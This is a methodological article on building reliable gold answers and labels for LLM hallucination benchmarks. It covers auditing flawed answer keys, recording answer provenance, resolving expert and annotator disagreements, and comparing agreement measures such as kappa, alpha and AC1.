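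GPQA's figures allow a rough estimate of how many faulty questions would pass validation by luck. Suppose all the disputed questions, 26% of the set, were faulty and both validators guessed among four options on them. Both would match the key on one in sixteen of these, or 1.6% of the full set. To reach 65% accuracy overall, each validator would have to be right on about 79% of the sound questions, so the sound questions both got right would make up about 46% of the full set. Faulty questions would then be about 3.4% of those on which both validators matched the key (1.6 / 47.8). The share would be higher if writers and validators had the same misconceptions, and lower if many of the disputed questions were sound.

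Later audits haven't established how many answer keys are wrong. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used a statistical model of question difficulty and model ability to look for suspicious keys, and flagged 6 of 165 Diamond questions. Typically, weak models answered these almost at random, while strong models agreed on an option that the key marked wrong. An incorrect key would produce that pattern, but so would a correctly keyed question written with a convincing wrong option.

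*Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) includes a hand check of three suspicious Diamond questions. There was independent support for the view that one question's key was wrong, and another question was ambiguous. On the third, the models had simply chosen a wrong option. Statistical flags identify flawed questions more reliably on some other tests. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025), manual inspection confirmed real flaws in up to 84% of flagged questions. Such flags are useful for choosing which questions an expert should reread.

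### MedXpertQA's inherited answers

Zuo and colleagues took the answers for MedXpertQA from exams and textbooks, so their licensed physicians mainly had to check whether the language models' rewriting had damaged the questions. They deleted 223 questions and corrected most of the others they flagged.

In the text-only part, the most common fault by far was an option that didn't fit the question, which reviewers found in 399 questions. Another 290 questions, most of them with images, had inconsistent information. Rewriting an exam question therefore seems risky even when the original key is correct. Adding an option is especially risky, because the new "wrong" answer may be right.

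MedXpertQA's published guidelines required physicians to look for factual errors, missing information and faulty logic, but not to answer each question before looking at the key. The gold answers therefore depend heavily on the original exam answers, which can go out of date. For a benchmark about current practice, experts should answer old exam questions afresh.

### What to record with each answer

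A gold answer such as "1,000 mg" is hard to defend or update without a record of where it came from. For the paracetamol question suggested earlier, which specified UK guidance, a healthy 70 kg adult and a single dose, the record might look like this:

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Gold answer | 1,000 mg |
| Accepted variants | 1 g; two 500 mg tablets |
| Numeric range | None |
| Evidence | Title and section of the guidance, the exact wording, and the date the expert read it |
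| Jurisdiction | United Kingdom |
| Valid as of | January 2026; check again when the guidance changes |
| Experts' first answers | Both 1,000 mg, given separately |
| Experts' confidence | 98% and 95% |
| Rejected answers | 4,000 mg, which is the limit for a whole day |

Each gold answer should have a list of accepted variants, so that correct responses aren't marked wrong for trivial differences in form. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* gives the example of a grader that accepts "4" but marks "4.00" wrong. The list should include equivalent units, brand and generic names, and common abbreviations.

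Adding accepted ranges to numeric gold answers can change scores nearly as much as removing questions with conflicting sources. When Haas and colleagues removed the 145 questions with conflicting sources, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 54.0 to 56.5. They then added accepted ranges to the numeric answers without removing any more questions, and the score rose to 58.4. The score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on all questions and accuracy on attempted ones.

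The accepted ranges depend mainly on the size of the number. Small counts and fixed quantities must match exactly, medium-sized quantities can be off by about 1%, and very large ones by about 5%. This works reasonably well for general knowledge but can produce odd results. For a question about the "exact number" of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, any answer within about 105,000 of the gold answer counts as correct.

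In medicine or law, the size of a number is a poor guide to how much error is acceptable. A blood sodium level of 126 is only 5% higher than 120, but a doctor might treat the two patients differently. A filing deadline of 30 days allows no error. Experts should set the range of acceptable answers themselves, based on rounding, differences between valid methods and whether the error could change a decision.

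The question should also name the exact quantity it asks for. During work on *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a language model checking the gold answers found one that was off by 30.7%. A half-life is 30.7% shorter than a mean lifetime (1 − ln 2 ≈ 0.307), so someone had almost certainly confused the two. The wrong figure would have looked plausible to anyone who searched for it. The team rewrote the question to ask explicitly for the "mean lifetime".

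Dates and versions cause similar trouble. Two annotators checked 120 gold answers about changing documents for *VersionRAG* (2025) and found that four (3.3%, interval 1.3% to 8.3%) were wrong or only partly right. Two of the four relied on the wrong order of software versions, and another answered for one version when the question hadn't named any. Wei and colleagues banned the phrase "as of 2023" from SimpleQA because it made questions sound contrived, and instead chose facts that wouldn't change. Specialised benchmarks often can't limit themselves to such facts, because the answers to the most important questions in tax or medicine change.

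Recording each expert's confidence takes little effort and helps the builder see which questions need more time. If two experts agree but each is only 55% confident, they have probably made the same educated guess, and a third should review the question. Keeping the rejected answers lets anyone who later challenges the gold answer check whether the experts already considered the alternative.

### When competent authorities conflict

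Experts can disagree without any of them being wrong. For *From Small to Large* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 audited the answer keys of 612 medical questions. It chose its own answer before rating each key, and a second reviewer, told to defend the key, re-examined every complaint. Among the 445 questions on which four leading models disagreed, the second reviewer upheld 60 complaints. Only six of these involved a key that was plainly wrong or outdated, while 15 involved a question with another equally defensible answer and 39 a question that was ambiguous or otherwise flawed. Clinicians should still check these verdicts, but the results suggest that a benchmark builder who looks only for wrong answers will miss most of the faulty questions.

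Respectable authorities give different answers to the question "At what age should a woman at average risk start breast screening?" The US Preventive Services Task Force recommends starting at 40, while England's National Health Service first invites women between the ages of 50 and 53. Either answer from a model matches the guidance of one of these authorities.

When authorities disagree on the answer, the builder can rewrite the question to name one of them, as in "According to the US Preventive Services Task Force's 2024 recommendation...". This produces one clear answer and is usually the best choice when the conflict comes from a country, date or edition that the question left out. However, the new question is less realistic, because patients seldom name a guideline, and it no longer tests whether a model's response accounts for where someone lives.

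Accepting both answers keeps the question's original wording, but it makes the question easier and can lead to bad advice being marked correct. A patient in Manchester who receives only the American recommendation may expect an appointment that the health service won't offer. Accepting several answers makes sense when any of them would serve the person who asked, as with two equally recommended first-line drugs.

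Excluding disputed questions is simple, and FACTS Parametric did so when a minor correction couldn't fix them. But exclusion can make models look safer than they are. Suppose 50 of 500 candidate questions are disputed, and a model gives answers that no authority supports on 40% of those and 10% of the rest. Its error rate is 13% on all 500 questions but 10% on the 450 that remain after exclusion. Disputed questions are also the ones on which users most need careful advice.

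When a question has many correct answers, the builder can keep the question and remove only the doubtful answers. *Evaluation of retrieval-based QA on QUEST-LOFT* (2025) sorts candidate answers into clear matches, clear failures and debatable cases, and leaves the debatable ones out of the score, so a model neither gains nor loses by including them. However, someone has to judge every candidate.

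When the conflict itself matters to users, it's better to include it in the gold answer. For breast screening, a correct response would say that the starting age depends on the country and give the right age for each country it mentions. Questions like this take longer to grade and belong in a separate set with its own score. The builder should also publish how many questions they rewrote, accepted with several answers or excluded.

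### Who is an expert for a given question

Benchmark builders should judge expertise for each question, because a job title is too broad a guide. A medical licence doesn't make a dermatologist a good source on chemotherapy doses, and a solicitor in London may not know the time limits in Scotland. A reasonable test is whether the person regularly answers this kind of question at work, in the right jurisdiction, and has done so recently enough to know the current rules. Experts also need an easy way to skip questions outside their field.

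Huang and colleagues set unusually strict requirements for their specialists. Each specialist proposed six research questions in areas where they had published at least one peer-reviewed paper as first author, then chose the three resulting reports they felt most confident about. They also knew that full payment depended on passing hidden tests. On their own, these specialists still judged only 60.8% of the planted claims correctly. Credentials are a sensible minimum, but the builder still has to measure accuracy with questions whose answers are already known.

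General ability and web access do not replace knowledge of the field. GPQA's non-expert validators spent more than half an hour per question on average but got 34% right, compared with 25% for guessing.

GPQA cost about $120,000, excluding the salary of the researcher who ran it. Experts earned nearly $100 an hour on average. A typical budget allowed 30 minutes to write a question, 15 minutes for each of two expert validators and 20 minutes for each of three non-experts, or two hours per question in total. The whole project cost about $600 for each of the 198 questions in the Diamond set.

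A builder who doesn't need the non-experts could do the same work for much less. At $100 an hour, an hour of expert time on each of 300 questions costs $30,000. GPQA's figures imply that at least one validator disagreed with the writer on roughly half the questions. If the same happened here, 150 questions would be disputed, and having another expert spend 30 minutes on each would add $7,500.

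## Labelling responses and settling disagreements

A gold answer lets annotators check only the claim that answers the prompt. A page-long response about cystic fibrosis may contain thirty other claims, which they have to check separately. Even medically trained readers miss most of the errors in text like this, so a labelling project needs ways to find missed errors and to settle disagreements.

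### From training to first labels

Annotators should train on responses whose correct labels the builder already knows. Some of these responses should be correct, because people who practise only on errors may learn to flag everything. One example in Cecil and Freedman's guidelines gives freezing times said to kill a parasite in pork: 6 days at 20°F, 12 days at 10°F and 20 days at 5°F. Colder meat should need less time, so a careful reader can spot the problem before looking anything up.

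For TRIVIA+, described in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, researchers trained 18 annotators in two rounds, auditing their labels and explaining systematic mistakes. Afterwards, a single annotator was right about 77% of the time, and two who agreed were right 89% of the time. If their mistakes had been unrelated, two who agreed on a yes-or-no label would have been right about 92% of the time (0.77² / (0.77² + 0.23²)), so the annotators probably still shared some misunderstandings.

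In the pilot, every annotator labels the same fifty or so responses and the builder reads each disagreement. *FEQA* (2020), a study of machine-written summaries, found in its pilot that annotators couldn't agree on whether a sentence in which Chelsea beat Chelsea 5–3 was faithful to the article, because nobody had told them how to label nonsense. The researchers replaced the single question with a decision tree that separates meaningless sentences from false ones. After a change like this, the builder should run another pilot on new responses and relabel anything labelled under the old rule.

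For the main set, at least two first-pass annotators should label each response without seeing each other's labels, any automated grader's verdict or the model's name. Annotators who know a response came from a highly rated model may check it less carefully. The builder should also delete phrases in which a model names itself, and shuffle the responses so that each annotator sees a mix of models. Annotators should mark any false words and give a one-sentence reason for the adjudicator to read.

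Expert annotators also need enough time. In *MEDHALU*, Agarwal, Jin and colleagues gave 30 medical experts guidelines, a video tutorial and two hours to judge 50 answers each, or 2.4 minutes per answer. Most of the answers were deliberate falsehoods generated with GPT-3.5. The experts still scored only 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.57 for laypeople. Agarwal and colleagues rejected the work of anyone who failed random attention checks, but such checks can't detect an attentive reader who doesn't know that a dose is wrong.

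### Reading the whole response or checking its parts

People who give one label to a whole text tend to pass it if most of it is right. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, studied four sets of summaries in which people had given each summary a single label. Under the usual definition, a summary should fail if even one sentence is unsupported. The researchers had five language models rate every sentence, then compared the human labels with each summary's lowest and average ratings. The human labels followed the average more closely for all five models on two of the sets, and for three of the five on the other two.

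An annotator then checked sentences that all five models had flagged in summaries that people had labelled "faithful", and confirmed 61 of 78 as unsupported. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people average over the sentences, but the labellers may not have noticed the errors. The labels fit both explanations, because a labeller would write "faithful" after either overlooking an error or forgiving it. Either way, it is safer to have annotators judge each part of a response and then derive the overall label by rule.

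In MDHJudgments, Cecil and Freedman's set of medical chatbot responses, annotators first rated each response as a whole on a three-point scale and then labelled it section by section. The correlation between a response's accuracy rating and its share of faulty sections was only −0.39. Most responses with at least three sections and a perfect average rating had an error in at least one section.

Checking individual claims requires even closer reading, but it takes longer, and a claim can lose its meaning out of context. For example, an annotator can't judge whether "Take it twice a day" is true without knowing which drug it refers to. Cecil and Freedman instead split responses into sections at line breaks and let annotators see the surrounding text.

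Readers can miss an error even in a smaller unit of text. In *MedFact* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2025), medical professionals read short Chinese texts, half of which contained exactly one factual error, and located 66% of the errors. The builders had removed texts that seven models all judged correctly, so these errors were probably harder to find than most.

### How MDHJudgments looked for missed errors

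Two open models, Gemma 3 and Qwen3, generated 401 of the 541 responses in MDHJudgments. GPT-4.1 generated the other 140 and was instructed to insert a factual error. The first-pass annotators were eight medical experts, six students in medical training and six AI researchers. Cecil and Freedman focused on 1,741 sections, each read by at least two annotators who all agreed that it contained a claim.

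The annotators gave the same verdict on 1,339 of these sections, or 77%. They unanimously found an error in only six of them.

Next, Cecil and Freedman asked GPT-5 to look for factual problems. Their prompt warned that errors were "fairly rare" and told the model to be very confident before reporting one. They then assembled 834 sections for adjudication:

| Why the section went to adjudicators | Sections |
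|---|---|
| First-pass annotators disagreed | 402 |
| Only GPT-5 found an error | 389 |
| GPT-4.1 should have inserted an error, but nobody found one | 35 |
| Annotators found an error, but GPT-5 didn't | 8 |

General practitioners and fact-checkers reviewed the sections separately. The fact-checkers had passed a recruitment platform's skills test. Both groups gave a first opinion and read the comments from annotators or GPT-5, without knowing which had written them. The doctors relied on what they already knew, while the fact-checkers had to find a trusted source and copy out the relevant sentences. The doctors found errors in 692 sections and the fact-checkers in 596.

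The next table compares GPT-5 and a typical first-pass annotator with three versions of the final labels. Precision is the share of flagged sections that count as errors under the final labels.

| Final labels | Who flagged errors | Precision | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous first-pass labels only | GPT-5 | 2% | 83% |
| First-pass labels plus doctors' verdicts | GPT-5 | 90% | 71% |
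| First-pass labels plus doctors' verdicts | One annotator | 87% | 21% |
| First-pass labels plus fact-checkers' verdicts | GPT-5 | 90% | 80% |
| First-pass labels plus fact-checkers' verdicts | One annotator | 75% | 20% |

Against the unanimous labels, GPT-5 found five of the six errors. But its 2% precision implies that it flagged between 200 and 330 sections, nearly all of which counted as false alarms because every annotator had passed them. A builder who relied on these labels alone would have dismissed GPT-5 as useless. Its precision rose to 90% partly because adjudicators upheld most of its flags, and partly because the disputed sections, where errors were common, were added.

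Many of the missed errors were serious. In 35% of their first judgements, before they read any comments, the doctors said the section contained incorrect information that would hinder the patient's actions or understanding. GPT-5 also missed between 20% and 30% of the errors that adjudicators upheld, so it couldn't have replaced the human readers.

### How far to trust the adjudicators

The first-pass annotators were not asked to look for some of the errors they "missed". Their guidelines excluded checking citations, and the section labels didn't cover missing information. The doctors' instructions, however, listed a non-existent publication as an example of a minor error. Of the sections in which doctors upheld an error, 21% had a comment about citations and 22% had one about missing information. Even if annotators caught none of the errors in those sections, a typical annotator would have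 caught only about 37% of the rest (21 / 57). The change in criteria therefore explains some of the misses, but probably not most.

The comments are a more serious concern because, as Cecil and Freedman acknowledge, a convincing but wrong comment could sway an adjudicator. The doctors' form made this more likely by asking them to judge the section again "assuming the comments are correct". After this step, the share of judgements that found an error rose from 65% to 85%. In 12% of judgements, the doctor first said they couldn't decide without research. Almost all of these changed to finding an error once the doctor had read the comments, and only two sections ended up with no error.

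The fact-checkers, who had to look for evidence, initially couldn't decide in 35% of their judgements. They eventually found the section correct in nearly a quarter of those cases. The contrast suggests that the form led doctors to accept some comments they should have rejected, although the two groups were unsure about different sections. GPT-5's precision was also 90% against the fact-checkers' verdicts, so the wording can't explain most of its success. A better form would ask whether the comment is correct, and the builder could plant false comments to measure how often adjudicators accept them.

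Comments can also help an expert catch a missed error. One response listed ulcerative colitis as a cause of greasy stools, and the doctor who reviewed it saw nothing wrong. After reading GPT-5's comment that the disease affects only the colon, the doctor agreed that the response was wrong, because the body absorbs fat further up the gut.

The choice of sections also favours GPT-5. Adjudicators reviewed the sections that GPT-5 had flagged, while errors that only another detector would have found stayed labelled "no error". Cecil and Freedman tested this by running the same prompt nine more times without sending the new flags to adjudicators. GPT-5's median precision against the doctors' labels fell from 90% to 82%, and its share of errors caught fell from 71% to 67%. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which had contributed nothing to the pool, reached 83% precision and caught 59% of errors.

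Nobody adjudicated a random sample of the sections that both GPT-5 and the annotators had passed, so the total number of errors is unknown. A builder can estimate how many were missed by having adjudicators check a small sample of these sections. If 1,000 sections have no flags and adjudicators find errors in 6 of a random 200, about 30 of the 1,000 contain errors. The adjudicators shouldn't know which sections came from the random sample.

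The adjudicators also agreed poorly with each other. Two doctors reviewed each of 114 sections and gave the same verdict on 81%, but both found no error in only two sections. Because doctors found errors in most sections, they would often have matched by chance, and their chance-corrected agreement was close to zero (an alpha of 0.05). Pairs of fact-checkers agreed on 67% of 203 sections.

Annotators can give the same label while disagreeing about the facts. One response said that people with cystic fibrosis typically need 200–300% of the standard calorie intake. The fact-checker called this an overstatement and cited a children's hospital, which said that many teenagers with the disease need 30–50% more calories than others. The doctor thought the response's figure was about right for many children. Both labelled the section as an error because it contained other mistakes, such as describing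 a nutrition shake for diabetics as a cystic fibrosis formula. Labelling each claim separately would have revealed the disagreement about calories.

### Checking MedExpert in both directions

Cecil and Freedman repeated the exercise on *MedExpert* (Yarmohammadi, DeLucia and colleagues, 2026), a set of 540 chatbot responses about prenatal care and young adults' mental health that clinicians had labelled. GPT-5 flagged 65 sections that the clinicians had passed, and doctors upheld 51 of the flags (78%).

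The errors ranged from trivial to dangerous. One response contained the false claim that patients put their feet in stirrups for amniocentesis, a test in which a clinician draws fluid from the womb through the abdomen. Another contained the claim that bleeding after the test is normal, although patients should report it.

The 78% applies only to sections that GPT-5 picked out, so it isn't the share of all MedExpert's errors that the clinicians missed. Cecil and Freedman also warn that their doctors used a broader definition of factual error than MedExpert did, and that the result is not an audit of MedExpert on its own terms.

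The doctors also reviewed 59 sections in which MedExpert's clinicians had marked an error and GPT-5 hadn't. They upheld 32 and rejected 27. MedExpert's labels therefore seem to include false alarms as well as misses.

Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026) found many more false alarms in *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* Five clinicians rechecked all 225 sentences that MedExpert's annotators had marked as factually wrong, and kept only 86. They reclassified 29 of the other 139 as omissions and 39 as general comments, so many of the original complaints may have been fair but put in the wrong category.

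These clinicians saw votes and reasoning from six models. In the paper's main tests, none of the six labelled more than about a quarter of the 225 sentences false, so the votes may have nudged the clinicians towards accepting sentences. GPT-5's comments could have pushed Cecil and Freedman's doctors the other way.

Benchmark builders should recheck some items that annotators passed and some that they failed. Rechecking only the passed items can raise the error rate but not lower it, and rechecking only the failed items has the opposite effect.

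### When models propose the new labels

Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, reassessed the human labels in QAGS-C and SummEval, two older sets of news summaries. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged each summary, gave a reason and quoted any unsupported words. At least one model disagreed with the original label on 41 of the 235 summaries in QAGS-C and 242 of the 1,600 in SummEval. Two people adjudicated all 41 disagreements from QAGS-C and 100 from SummEval.

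The adjudicators changed 22 QAGS-C labels and 78 SummEval labels. Of the SummEval changes, 56 were from sound to hallucinated and 22 were the other way. The overall hallucination rate rose from 51.9% to 56.2% in QAGS-C and from 18.4% to 20.5% in SummEval. The 20.5% figure includes corrections from only the 100 summaries that the adjudicators reviewed. If the other 142 followed the same pattern, the rate would be about 23.5%.

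The original labels clearly contain mistakes, but the procedure gave the models too much influence. The adjudicators were two of the paper's authors, both computer scientists. They used their own definitions of hallucination and saw the original label and both models' reasons before deciding. If they still disagreed after discussion, the label was decided by a vote in which the original label, the two models and the two adjudicators each counted as one vote. When the models agreed with each other against the original label, they needed only one adjudicator's support to win three to two.

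Atasoy and colleagues also kept the original label whenever both models agreed with it, so errors that the original annotators and both models missed stayed in the set. Gemini's accuracy on QAGS-C rose from 87.7% to 96.2% under the new labels. Some of that increase is probably real, but a fair test would use adjudicators who hadn't seen Gemini's answers.

### Choosing how to settle a disagreement

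Majority voting works when annotators are usually right and make unrelated mistakes, as in the earlier example of three experts who were each right 80% of the time. TRIVIA+ saved effort by starting with two annotators, adding two more if the first two disagreed, and adding a final two if the four still had no clear majority.

Voting works badly when most annotators miss most errors. Suppose 100 of 1,000 sections contain an error. Each of three annotators independently catches 20% of the errors and wrongly flags 1% of the sound sections:

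| Rule for marking a section as an error | Errors caught (of 100) | Sound sections flagged (of 900) |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator's label | 20 | 9 |
| Majority of three | 10 | 0.3 |
| All three agree | 1 | 0 |
| At least one flag | 49 | 27 |

A majority vote catches only half as many errors as a single annotator. Sending the 76 sections with at least one flag to an adjudicator is much better, because the adjudicator can keep the 49 real errors and reject most of the false alarms. In practice, annotators tend to notice the same obvious errors and miss the same subtle ones, so the gap between the rules would be smaller.

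The right method depends on why people disagree:

| Cause | How to recognise it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Careless miss | The annotator accepts the error once someone points it out | Have an adjudicator check the evidence |
| Unclear guideline | Annotators agree on the facts but give different labels | Discuss the case, rewrite the rule and relabel every item it affects |
| Real expert dispute | Both experts stand by their labels after seeing each other's evidence | Keep both labels with their reasons |

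*VariErr NLI* (2024) used a second round of labelling to separate mistakes from real differences of judgement. Four annotators decided whether one statement followed from another in 500 pairs and gave a reason for each label. Two months later, the same annotators judged the pooled labels and reasons without knowing who had written them (*From Ground Truth to Measurement*, 2026). An annotator who rejects their own earlier reason probably made a mistake, while one who accepts it again has a stable opinion. A builder with a small budget could run the second round on disputed items only.

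Discussing disagreements until annotators reach consensus helps find gaps in the guideline, because annotators have to explain which rule they applied. It is less reliable for settling facts, since a confident or senior colleague can win without better evidence. When a discussion exposes a bad rule, the builder has to recheck every label the rule could have affected, not just the one that prompted the discussion. For example, if annotators were split over whether an invented citation counts as a hallucination, every response with a citation would need rechecking.

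An adjudicator's verdict shouldn't automatically settle a dispute between experts. One response in MDHJudgments included the claim that Rocky Mountain spotted fever, a tick-borne infection, can cause long-term fatigue. The fact-checker searched hospital websites, found no mention of this and labelled it a fabrication. The doctor said it is a possible complication for some people. A second doctor with access to specialist literature might resolve the disagreement, but another vote from someone using the same hospital websites would add very little.

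If a dispute survives that kind of check, the builder can keep the distribution of labels. The organisers of the SHROOM contests released the labels of five individual annotators. A detector then does well if it gives a 60% chance of hallucination to a response that three of the five experts thought was hallucinated. Distributions make sense only after someone has corrected the careless misses. If one expert found a real error and four overlooked it, a label of 20% would make a falsehood look like a matter of opinion.

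### What dropping disputed items does

Dropping disputed items takes the least work, and it leaves only labels on which all the annotators agree. In the example with three annotators, it would remove nearly every section in which somebody had found an error. The set would keep about one error that all three had flagged, and 51 errors that nobody had noticed would stay labelled "sound". MDHJudgments would have kept only its 1,339 unanimous sections and six errors.

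Dropping items can also change which detector looks best. Suppose annotators agree that 100 responses are hallucinated and disagree about another 200, half of which really are hallucinated:

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Catches of the 100 agreed hallucinations | 95 | 90 |
| Catches of the 100 disputed hallucinations | 40 | 70 |
| Share caught if the builder drops disputed items | 95% | 90% |
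| Share caught if the builder keeps them | 67.5% | 80% |

Detector B is much better at finding subtle errors, but it ranks second on the smaller set. Both scores are also higher than they should be, because the builder removed the cases that people found hard.

Cecil and Freedman's own scores have a mild form of this problem. Cecil and Freedman left out sections on which two adjudicators of the same type disagreed, but most sections had only one adjudicator of each type, so such a disagreement was possible on only a few. If two doctors had reviewed all 834 sections and disagreed as often as they did on the 114 that two doctors did review, Cecil and Freedman would have left out about 160.

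If the builder has to drop items, it helps to publish them separately, with the reason for each removal. The builder should also keep every original label in the main set, with the annotator's background, the guideline version, the evidence and the adjudicator's verdicts before and after reading comments. Cecil and Freedman recorded the doctors' verdicts at both points, so other researchers can see how much the comments changed them and recalculate the results using only the first verdicts.

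## Calculating agreement

Once annotators have labelled the same responses separately, the builder can calculate how consistently they applied the guideline. A 1988 survey mentioned in *Cross-replication Reliability* (Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo, 2021) compared 43 measures of agreement. Even common measures can give very different results for the same labels. The first-pass labels in MDHJudgments score 0.81 on one and 0.15 on another.

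None of these measures shows whether the labels are true. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, point out that two observers can share a prejudice and both be wrong.

### Raw agreement and chance

Cecil and Freedman counted every pair of first-pass annotators who had labelled the same section. Both annotators found an error in 313 pairs, neither did in 10,859, and they differed in 2,045. Raw agreement is the share of pairs that match:

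> (313 + 10,859) / 13,217 = 84.5%

A section with two annotators contributes one pair and a section with eight contributes 28, so sections with many annotators dominate this figure. If every section has equal weight, raw agreement is 88%.

Both figures are high partly because the annotators rarely flagged anything. Only 10.1% of the labels in these pairs were "error". Two people who each flagged a random 10.1% of sections without reading them would both flag 1.0% of sections and both pass 80.8%, so they would agree 81.8% of the time. The real annotators' agreement was less than three percentage points higher. High raw agreement can even be worse than chance. In an example that Artstein and Poesio discuss, 95% of items belong to one category, so random labelling at that rate would produce 90.5% agreement, and annotators who agree on 90% of items have done slightly worse.

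Chance-corrected measures adjust for this with the same basic formula:

> (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The result is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative for anything lower. The measures differ in how they estimate chance agreement.

### Five models of chance

In the formulas below, p₁ and p₂ are the shares of items that the first and second annotators flag as hallucinated, and p is the average of p₁ and p₂.

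| Measure | Chance agreement for a yes-or-no label | What "chance" means |
|---|---|---|
| S, or the G-index | 1/2 | Both annotators flip a coin for every item |
| Cohen's kappa | p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) | Each annotator flags items at random, at their own usual rate |
| Scott's pi and Fleiss' kappa | p² + (1 − p)² | All annotators flag items at random, at one shared rate |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Almost the same as pi | Someone shuffles all the labels and deals them out again |
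| Gwet's AC1 | 2p(1 − p) | Annotators guess on only some items, and flip a coin when they do |

Cohen's kappa (1960) measures agreement between two specific annotators and calculates chance agreement from each one's own flagging rate. If one flags 20% of responses and the other 5%, chance agreement is lower than if both flagged at their average rate, as in Scott's pi. Kappa is therefore never below pi, and is higher when the rates differ. This is odd, because a difference in flagging rates is itself a form of disagreement.

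Joseph Fleiss extended the calculation to several annotators in 1971. Raw agreement on an item is the share of annotator pairs that chose the same label. If two of three annotators flag a response, one of the three pairs matches, so the item scores one third. The builder averages these scores over all items and then corrects for chance. Fleiss named his measure kappa, but Artstein and Poesio note that it generalises Scott's pi, because it estimates chance agreement from one set of label rates shared by all annotators.

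Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, works from disagreement instead:

> alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

For two annotators and a yes-or-no label, this becomes:

> alpha = 1 − (n − 1) × s / (n₀ × n₁)

Here s is the number of items on which the annotators disagreed, n is the total number of labels (twice the number of items), and n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of "no" and "yes" labels. In Krippendorff's example, Meg and Owen judge ten items and disagree on four. They use "no" 14 times and "yes" six times, so alpha is 1 − (19 × 4) / (14 × 6) = 0.095. Alpha is low even though they agreed on 60% of the items, because random labelling with the same proportions of "yes" and "no" would have produced nearly as much agreement.

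Alpha also works when some labels are missing. Krippendorff weights the pairs of labels so that each item counts in proportion to its number of labels, and ignores any item with only one. For ordered scales, such as "accurate", "mostly accurate" and "inaccurate", alpha counts a disagreement between adjacent values as smaller than one between values further apart. In another of his examples, four people judge 12 items using five values, with seven labels missing. Alpha is 0.743 if the values are treated as unordered categories and 0.815 if they are treated as ranks.

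Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, assumes instead that an annotator either knows the answer and labels the item correctly, or doesn't know and picks one of the two labels at random. Chance agreement can then happen only on items where somebody guessed, and the two labels match on half of those. Guesses can't be observed, so he estimates their frequency as 4p(1 − p), which equals 1 when annotators flag half the items and approaches 0 when they flag almost none or almost all. Chance agreement is half this estimate, which gives the 2p(1 − p) in the table.

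Only alpha covers several annotators, missing labels and ordered scales in its standard form:

| Measure | Several annotators | Missing labels | Ordered scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | Yes, averaged over pairs | Yes, averaged over pairs | No |
| Cohen's kappa | Only in extended versions | No | Yes, as weighted kappa |
| Fleiss' kappa | Yes | No, every item needs the same number of labels | No |
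| Krippendorff's alpha | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gwet's AC1 | Yes | Not in the 2008 formula | Yes, as a related measure called AC2 |

### One set of labels, eight results

It also helps to calculate agreement on each label separately. For "error", the formula is:

> agreement on "error" = 2 × both flagged / (2 × both flagged + split)

This is the chance that, when one annotator in a pair has flagged a section, the other has flagged it too. Applying each two-rater measure to the MDHJudgments pairs gives these results:

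| Measure | Chance agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | – | 84.5% |
| S, or the G-index | 50% | 0.69 |
| Cohen's kappa | 80.6–81.8% | 0.15–0.20 |
| Scott's pi | 81.8% | 0.15 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 81.8% | 0.15 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 18.2% | 0.81 |
| Agreement on "error" | – | 23% |
| Agreement on "no error" | – | 91% |

Cohen's kappa can only be given as a range, from 0.15 to 0.20, because the published counts don't show whether the first or second annotator flagged the error when a pair disagreed. Kappa is 0.15 if each flagged it in half of those cases, and 0.20 if the same one flagged it every time.

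The gap between alpha and AC1 comes entirely from their chance terms. Under pi and alpha, two annotators who rarely flag anything would agree by chance most of the time, because both would pass most sections. Under AC1, rare flags are a sign that annotators seldom guessed, so little chance agreement is removed. For a yes-or-no label, the chance terms of pi and AC1 always add up to 100%, as 81.8% and 18.2% do here. The two measures differ more as the flagging rate moves away from one half.

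Agreement on "error" is probably the most useful number in the table for a hallucination benchmark. When one annotator found an error, the other had usually found none in the same section.

### The same annotators at different prevalence

Kappa also changes when the annotators stay the same and only the prevalence changes. Suppose two annotators are each right 95% of the time, on hallucinated and sound responses alike, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so raw agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% at any prevalence. Gwet's general formula for kappa then reduces to the following, where P is the prevalence:

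> kappa = 0.81 × P(1 − P) / (0.81 × P(1 − P) + 0.0475)

| Prevalence | Kappa | AC1 | Agreement on "hallucinated" | Share of one annotator's flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.81 | 0.81 | 90.5% | 95% |
| 20% | 0.73 | 0.85 | 79% | 83% |
| 10% | 0.61 | 0.87 | 66% | 68% |
| 5% | 0.45 | 0.89 | 50% | 50% |
| 1% | 0.14 | 0.89 | 19% | 16% |

The annotators are equally good in every row, but the usefulness of their labels varies. At a prevalence of 5%, 50 of 1,000 responses are hallucinated. Each annotator correctly flags about 47 of these and wrongly flags about 47 of the 950 sound responses, so about half of the flags are false alarms.

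### Is low kappa a defect or a fair warning?

Kappa can be low even when raters agree on almost every item, if most items fall into one category. Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti drew attention to this in 1990, and researchers have since called it the kappa paradox. Gwet treats it as a defect. In one of his examples, two raters sort 125 people into "+" and "−". They agree on "+" for 118 people and disagree on the other seven. Raw agreement is 94.4%, but Scott's pi, a similar coefficient, is −0.03, which he calls the opposite of what intuition suggests. Gwet's own coefficient, AC1, is 0.94 for the same ratings.

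His intuition is less convincing if "−" stands for "hallucinated". The two raters flagged seven items between them and did not agree on any of them. That would rightly worry a builder who needs to find hallucinations, and pi reflects the problem better than AC1 does.

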